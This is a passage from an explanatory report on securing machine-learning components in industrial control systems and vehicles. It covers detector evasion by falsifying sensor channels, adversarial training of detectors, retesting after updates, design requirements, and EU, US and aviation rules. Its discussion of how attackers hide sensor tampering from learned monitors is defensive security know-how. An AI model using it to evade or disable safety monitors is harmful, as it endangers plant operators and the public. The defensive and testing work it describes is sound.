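Tests on a learned detector can at least show how few channels an attacker sometimes needs to alter. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites an experiment by Zizzo and colleagues on a water-treatment testbed. In it, altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors hid real attacks from a neural network, though a better attacker might need to alter fewer.

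The worst impact is harder to replace. The review found that work on nonlinear systems usually leaves out the requirement that the attack stay hidden. A designer can instead bound the worst impact from both sides. The worst attack found in a search gives a lower bound, and a robust-design calculation gives an upper bound, provided the assumed error limit holds. If the bounds are far apart, the designer needs a stronger search or a tighter proof.

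To estimate risk measures, the designer can retrain the component several times on different samples of the data and calculate the harm for each version. This captures uncertainty from training, but all the versions may share a weakness that comes from the data.

### Training a detector against a generated attacker

Engineers can also automate the loop by letting an attacker and a defender improve in turn. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) did this on a simulated chemical plant and a real robot arm that stacks six plastic blocks. The attacker altered sensor readings, commands and controller settings. A neural network predicted the effect of each change, and a search favoured attacks that brought the plant close to its safety limits or differed from earlier ones.

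The detector started with random settings. After each attack, the team collected the data it had misjudged, added representative examples from earlier rounds and retrained it. The process stopped when the detector consistently exceeded a chosen score. In one comparison on the chemical plant, the full method needed 68 data logs to reach the stopping point, while a basic version needed 224.

The team then compared the evolved detector with three earlier designs, which predict normal readings and flag large differences. The table gives results for attacks that were not in the training set:

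| Test bed | Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Evolved | 86.4% | 6.8% |
| Chemical plant | Earlier designs | 100% | 34.9–36.9% |
| Robot arm | Evolved | 86.4% | 0% |
| Robot arm | Earlier designs | 11.4–31.8% | 0% |

The advantage is clear on the robot arm. On the chemical plant, the evolved detector gave far fewer false alarms, but it missed 14 of the 103 attacks, all of which forced a shutdown, while the earlier designs missed none.

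These results do not show that the detector would catch a new kind of attack. The "unseen" attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks, yet detection on the chemical plant fell from 97.1 per cent for seen attacks to 86.4 per cent for unseen ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the generated attacks do not cover everything an intelligent attacker might do.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four attack detectors on records of computer-network traffic. Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and left whole families of attacks out of training only to check that the substitute was realistic, which it was not. With thresholds set for 1 per cent false alarms, the detectors caught between 90.9 and 99.7 per cent of the altered attacks, but their average detection rates on the families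 left out of training were 76.2, 40.2, 25.8 and 22.8 per cent.

Network traffic has no plant physics to help a detector, so the drop may differ in a control loop. But *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) found a similar problem in industrial systems. Learned detectors with reported detection rates above 99 per cent caught only 3.2 to 14.7 per cent of some attack types missing from their training data. Training against generated attacks therefore helps against the kinds of attack the generator can produce. To estimate protection against other kinds, a designer should leave entire types of attack out of training and report the results for each type separately.

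### Testing again after every update

An update can improve a model's average score while breaking cases that used to work. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these new errors negative flips and finds that their rate is often of the same order as the gain in accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) finds the same effect for resistance to attack. State-of-the-art image classifiers that were more robust overall than their predecessors still failed in some cases where no attack on the earlier model had worked.

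Suppose the lane vehicle's old camera network resists attacks on 180 of 200 test pictures and the new one resists attacks on 186. The new network may resist attacks on 12 pictures where the old one failed, but fail on 6 where the old one resisted. An attacker needs only one of those 6. Engineers should compare the two versions picture by picture and investigate each new failure. Angioni and colleagues' training method reduces the number of these failures, but engineers still need to look for them.

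Replaying the old attacks is quick but not sufficient, because engineers tuned them to the old network. Angioni and colleagues optimise the attacks again for each version, and count a case as lost when an attack succeeds on the new model but none did on the old one. The engineers then need to run the new network in the complete control loop, because a lost case matters only if it can cause harm there.

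An update can also break an assumption made elsewhere in the design. Suppose the new camera network combines information from several pictures, so that its errors have the same standard deviation as before but barely change over four readings. Averaging then no longer reduces the camera's share of the noise, so the standard deviation of the averaged difference rises from 0.11 to 0.14 m. False alarms become more than six times as frequent, which engineers could not tell from the network's accuracy score.

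Compressing a network to fit the vehicle's computer also counts as an update. Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving, said they repeated simulation tests after compressing models for deployment.

### When the results improve but the system does not

Weak test attacks are the most common reason for false confidence. Zaro's checks are a good example of how to rule out this problem. When one attack search had little effect on two of the detectors, Zaro increased it from two passes to five, added a search designed for that type of model, and finally solved the attack problem exactly. The detectors withstood each of these attacks. However, they missed many attacks from families left out of training, so even an exact search covers only the kind of attack it was set up to find.

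An attacker working in a simulator may find failures that exist only there, and the defender may learn to prevent those while missing real ones. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in three simulators and treats a failure as invalid unless it occurs in all three. This saves effort, but a security designer should not simply discard failures that occur in only one or two, because one simulator may include a physical effect that the others lack.

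Comparing simulators would not reveal failures that none of them reproduces. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), simulation predicted only about two thirds of the failures on a physical robot. Another 28 image changes looked harmless in simulation but made the real robot leave its permitted area. The designer should therefore test the successful attacks on real equipment under safe conditions, along with a sample of those that looked harmless in simulation.

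A score can also improve for reasons unrelated to harm. Hu and colleagues' detector judged 92 per cent of the chemical plant's data windows correctly, but flagged only 36 per cent of the abnormal ones. Most windows were normal, so a detector could miss most of the abnormal ones and still have high accuracy. Even a measure of physical impact can mislead. According to the review, the easiest way to minimise the damage an attacker can do to a stable plant through the network is to set the controller's gain to zero. This removes the attacker's influence but leaves the plant uncontrolled, so the designer must also measure normal performance on every turn.

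Recorded data cannot test some of these points. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial control systems, found that most evaluations used a single split of a single dataset, and none approximated live operation. Such tests do not show whether a threshold will still work as conditions change or whether the alarm will come in time.

### Deciding when to stop

Failing to find an attack is a weak reason to stop. If 300 independent searches find nothing, the next search of the same kind has less than a 1 per cent chance of success, at 95 per cent confidence, but a different kind of search may succeed on the first try. Hu and colleagues' rule is to stop when the detector's score is consistently high enough. This is useful for ending a training run, but it does not limit the harm from missed attacks.

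A designer has better grounds for stopping when all of these conditions hold:

- The calculated worst harm is inside the safe set with room for ordinary noise. Where no calculation is possible, a larger search and a new team of attackers have both failed to increase the harm.
- Every attack that still works requires access that a specific lock, key or physical fact prevents.
- The next defence would cost more than the harm it could prevent, counting its false alarms and any new access it gives an attacker.

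The lane vehicle does not meet these conditions after two turns, because the sudden 1.7 m error still works and requires only access to the camera's report. If money or time for further turns runs out, the designer should restrict how the vehicle operates. For example, if driving more slowly reduced the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.05, the time between the averaged alarm and leaving the lane would roughly double. This would help against the growing error but not the sudden one, so the vehicle would still not be ready for any road where someone could alter the camera's report.

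The decision to stop applies only to the version the designer tested. The designer should restart the loop if the system gets a new model, supplier, sensor or operating area, or if a published attack contradicts an entry in the designer's record.

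## Writing the design requirements and checking that they are met

The engineer on the next project needs the designer's record of attacks and assumptions turned into instructions, and an assessor needs requirements that a design can fail. "The steering shall be robust to attack" is too vague for either of them. A better requirement is "Whatever an attacker writes to the camera's report, the position that the controller steers by shall never be wrong by more than 0.73 m." The attacker's access, the physical quantity and the limit are all explicit, so an assessor can check the requirement by feeding false reports into a vehicle.

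### Eight requirements, with their tests and costs

Calibration data belong in a store that nobody with access to the ordinary logs can change, because Shinohara and colleagues proved that nobody can tell from a dataset alone whether it is clean. The assessor uses every account in the inventory to try to alter a record, then repeats the trusted experiment and compares the results. Ten minutes of driving, measured with negligible instrument error, is enough to determine the lane vehicle's factor of 1.1 to within about 0.01. Even an attacker who knows the designer's target has to shift that factor by about 0.5 to make the loop unstable. This approach requires track time and separate storage, and engineers can no longer use the much larger fleet archive to set a gain.

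The monitor needs enough measurements to work out the safety-relevant output after losing any 2q channels, where q is the number an attacker may control. This requirement restates Al-Eryani's theorem. To show that the design meets it, the designer calculates the margin for every set of 2q channels and reports the worst. A plant with 40 channels has 91,390 such sets if q is 2, which a computer can check easily, but about 848 million if q is 5. Putting a few sensors out of the attacker's reach may be cheaper than adding more ordinary ones, though the operator then has to maintain the separate wiring and the locks.

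An alarm should test a quantity that physics constrains, such as an engine's remaining life, because attackers evaded a test on raw sensor data while greatly changing the model's prediction. The assessor should ask for a threshold in physical units, results against attackers who know how the alarm works, and a log of every alarm raised in service, including those caused by faulty equipment. Such an alarm requires expert knowledge of the plant, and staff have to respond to the false alarms.

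The designer should also state the worst harm that an attacker can do without setting off the alarm, since Urbina and colleagues showed that a detector can catch every test attack and still miss a damaging one. Calculating this figure requires a model of the plant. People who did not build the defence then try to exceed the figure, and one success shows that it is too low.

A fallback should share no sensor and no training data with the controller it replaces. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee fails if one learned part feeds both the obstacle detector and its backup. The assessor traces both sets of inputs through the inventory, then falsifies every signal the policy reads and checks that the fallback still keeps the plant safe. If the fallback contains its own network, the assessor has to test it together with the controller. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that both fail on the same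 picture less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pictures without a joint failure, and this covers only accidental failures. The requirement is likely to be expensive because it means extra hardware, and the simpler fallback controller sometimes stops the vehicle unnecessarily.

The whole response has to finish while the plant is still recoverable. A delay of 0.2 seconds shrank the lane vehicle's trigger set from 0.58 m to 0.20 m. The assessor should measure the time from the first false reading to the moment the steering moves, using the real hardware under its heaviest load, and should record the slowest run as well as the median. In the mobile network described earlier, timing the software alone would have missed most of the delay. If the response is too slow, the designers need faster hardware or, if they cannot shorten the response, a narrower operating range.

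Limits on what a learned part may command, which the kitchen robots largely lacked, are easy to test. If the lane vehicle's planner sends targets in whole centimetres from −30 to 30, the assessor can try all 61 permitted values, along with out-of-range, old and malformed ones. However, the limit also prevents the vehicle from moving further over when it has a good reason to, and it doesn't prevent a permitted move made for a false reason.

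Before every update, the designer should repeat the tests with attacks optimised for the new version, because an update can raise the average score and still make the system fail in cases it used to handle safely. The assessor checks that the test results belong to the exact version in service, which a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can establish. A network retrained every month needs twelve rounds of testing a year. Urgent security fixes also have to wait for testing, unless the operator can return to an earlier approved version in the meantime.

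### Requirements that conflict

These requirements affect one another, so the same people should write them together. For example, the lane vehicle's averaged alarm sounds far too often in normal driving. Suppose the requirement allows only one false alarm a month in a vehicle that drives for an hour a day. The threshold then has to rise from three standard deviations to 4.9, or 0.55 m:

| False alarms | Threshold | Steady offset an attacker can hold unnoticed | Time for the fallback to take over |
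|---|---|---|---|
| One step in 370 | 0.34 m | 0.40 m | 0.6 seconds |
| One a month | 0.55 m | 0.66 m | 0.1 seconds |

The last column covers the growing error. With a trusted sensor this inaccurate, the designer cannot have both rare false alarms and a comfortable response time. A better sensor would give both, and the designer can use the table to help justify its price.

### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

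In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and their partners published guidance on many of the same topics. It concerns operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

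The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. According to the guidance, companies typically use language models in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, and use predictive models closer to the equipment.

On oversight, they ask operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on one, to log the inputs and outputs, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before an operator notices. This would certainly happen in the lane vehicle, because nobody can review a command and take over in 0.6 seconds. People can only exercise judgement there in advance, by setting the limits and approving the fallback.

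The agencies want fail-safes to include thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and a plan for bypassing or replacing the AI. They prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network, so that the AI system does not become a permanent way in for an attacker. The guidance also covers matters that control research mostly ignores. It advises operators to negotiate the right to switch off AI features, to have vendors disclose signs that a product may give improper advice, and to train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

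Few of these recommendations come with numbers. In one worked example, an imaginary AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead has to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, but its false alarms need only be "rare". CISA and ASD's ACSC do tell operators to compare false alarms with the number of real events. If every lane vehicle has one false alarm a month and attackers target one vehicle in a thousand each year, staff will deal with 12,000 false alarms for each real attack.

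The guidance is voluntary. It warns that current international AI standards broadly suit ordinary IT systems, so operators have few standards written for OT.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to mislead the model. Providers may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, to make a system robust. If a system keeps learning in service, they must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The lane vehicle's camera network has such a loop because it labels its own training pictures.

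Robustness covers ordinary changes in equipment as well as attacks, so an assessor has to test both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which can change the look of the images a model receives.

Article 15 sets no numerical limit and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, turns the text into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. The lane vehicle's maker could answer yes to that check whether the largest camera error in the report was 0.3 m or 3 m.

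These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in water and electricity supply. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

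The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that serves only to optimise performance or add convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a model chooses the target level in a chemical tank to save pumping energy, for example, its legal status depends on whether a wrong target could make the tank overflow and hurt someone. The manufacturer therefore has to calculate the worst harm the model could cause before it can tell which rules apply.

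### Machinery and industrial control

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and comes closer to the technical requirements above. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. A machine that learns must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, or change its own settings in ways that could be dangerous. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them from corruption. They must also repeat risk assessment and risk reduction, much as in the design loop, and include hazards that could arise as the machine learns.

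According to Nemko Digital, a certification business, an approved third-party body must assess a safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the direct scope of Article 15. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, notes that harmonised AI standards under this regulation are not yet available, but that its existing safety requirements apply in full.

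The regulation describes the required result and leaves the method to the manufacturer. For the method, Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* directs manufacturers to the standards EN 50742, on protecting machinery against corruption, and IEC 62443-4-2, on the security of industrial components. EN 50742 was still a draft in late 2025, according to Nemko Digital.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial cybersecurity. It is not a law, so it has no single application date, but customers can demand it in contracts. Its security levels are based on the attacker's skill, resources and motivation, and range from protection against casual misuse to protection against a sophisticated, well-funded attack. These levels help designers decide which channels to treat as trusted. But a component can reach a high level even if nobody has worked out how far a false reading would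 move the plant's state.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectoral laws. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) is a voluntary specification that helps manufacturers build a convincing argument that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO has already marked it for revision. Its stated scope covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors but does not mention attackers, so a designer also needs a cybersecurity standard. It excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as the lane vehicle's cloud retraining service, but covers how such systems interact with the car. For updates, it has a section on retraining, revalidation and re-approval.

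Aviation rules are still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to adapt the specifications to particular branches of aviation. EASA (2026) also put separate draft guidance out for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

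EASA also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for training, alerts and a workable way to override the system. It proposes that AI tools used by aviation companies may need no approval of their own if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. Runtime assurance follows the same reasoning. An assessor would still have to decide what "independently" means, and the rule about shared sensors and training data is one possible test.

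### Where the rules stop short and where they go further

The table sets each requirement beside the nearest official text.

| Requirement | Nearest official text | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protected calibration data | Machinery Regulation: protect critical software and data | Which records the controller's design needs |
| Enough trusted measurements | CISA and ASD's ACSC: check AI output with alternative sensors | How many sensors, and how many may be false |
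| Alarm on a physical quantity | CISA and ASD's ACSC: set safe operating bounds and detect anomalies | Which quantity to test |
| Stated worst undetected harm | Article 15: an appropriate level of robustness | Any limit on the harm |
| Independent fallback | Article 15: backup or fail-safe plans | Whether the fallback may share sensors or data |
| Response time | CISA and ASD's ACSC: test for latency | How long the plant allows |
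| Command limits | Machinery Regulation: no action beyond the defined task and movement space | How to prove it when the controller is learned |
| Testing before updates | CISA and ASD's ACSC: validate models before deployment | Which attacks to repeat |

A manufacturer could meet most of the requirements in the middle column with a fallback that relies on the same falsified camera feed as the policy. The official texts are stronger on what happens after delivery. Engineers can use control theory to calculate how far a false reading moves a plant, but not to determine who must keep the evidence or answer for the decision. Under the Machinery Regulation, machines must keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years, and machines that learn must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Such records would have helped the operators at Maroochy Shire.

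### The case for and against numbers

A numerical requirement gives an assessor a clear basis for rejecting a design. Two assessors may disagree about whether a level of robustness is "appropriate", but they will agree that an offset of 0.66 m exceeds a limit of 0.5 m. Numbers also let them compare a new version with the old one and see where requirements conflict, for example when reducing false alarms slows the response.

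The main objection is false precision. The threshold of 4.9 standard deviations assumes that the noise is normal and that engineers have measured its standard deviation correctly. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than the measured one, false alarms become about nine times as frequent, or one every three or four days of use. Worse, a precise figure in a certificate may discourage people from asking about the assumptions.

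Some numerical requirements are also impossible to test. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle leaves its lane less than once in a million hours takes three million hours of driving without a departure, or over 340 years for one vehicle. Car-safety engineers already treat software differently from hardware for this kind of reason. The certification company exida (2025) describes a consensus that they analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. Hardware parts wear out at a rate engineers can measure, but software fails whenever it receives the wrong input, and an attacker can supply that input every time.

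This is a good argument against setting failure rates as requirements for learned components under attack. It is much weaker against limits on commands, response times or the harm from a given false reading, because none of these depends on how often somebody attacks. These limits depend on the plant model, so the requirement should state the range of conditions each figure is based on and how much the figure changes when an assumption is slightly wrong.

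Regulators could not choose one number for every plant, because half a second is ample for a chemical reactor but too long for some vehicles. They could instead require each designer to state the worst undetected harm and show how they calculated it. Article 15 already takes this approach to accuracy, requiring providers to declare it but not to reach a fixed score. Extending this duty to physical harm would let designers choose their method and still give assessors a calculation to check.

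The remaining objection is that the requirements are a burden. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, which industry groups addressed to the EU, expressed concern in its February 2026 version that authorities might interpret the new machinery requirements differently. According to IBF Solutions, the groups wanted some cybersecurity provisions postponed until 11 December 2027 and the AI provisions postponed by at least 24 months. The July amendment left the January 2027 date unchanged.

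Operators of old plants have a harder problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that much older equipment lacks standard data formats and computing power, and adding a trusted sensor may require shutting the plant down. European law lets machines already on the market under the old rules stay there, which reduces the cost for some operators but not the physical risk of adding a learned controller to old equipment.

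Stating requirements in numbers can make compliance cheaper for a slow plant. In the reactor example, a false pressure reading took nearly twenty hours to become dangerous. An operator who reads a separate mechanical gauge every eight hours would have at least two chances to notice, so the plant may not need a fast monitor or a second computer. If a plant is fast and cannot take another sensor, the owner can keep the existing controller and use AI only for advice, provided the operators have time to check that advice against something other than the data it was based on.
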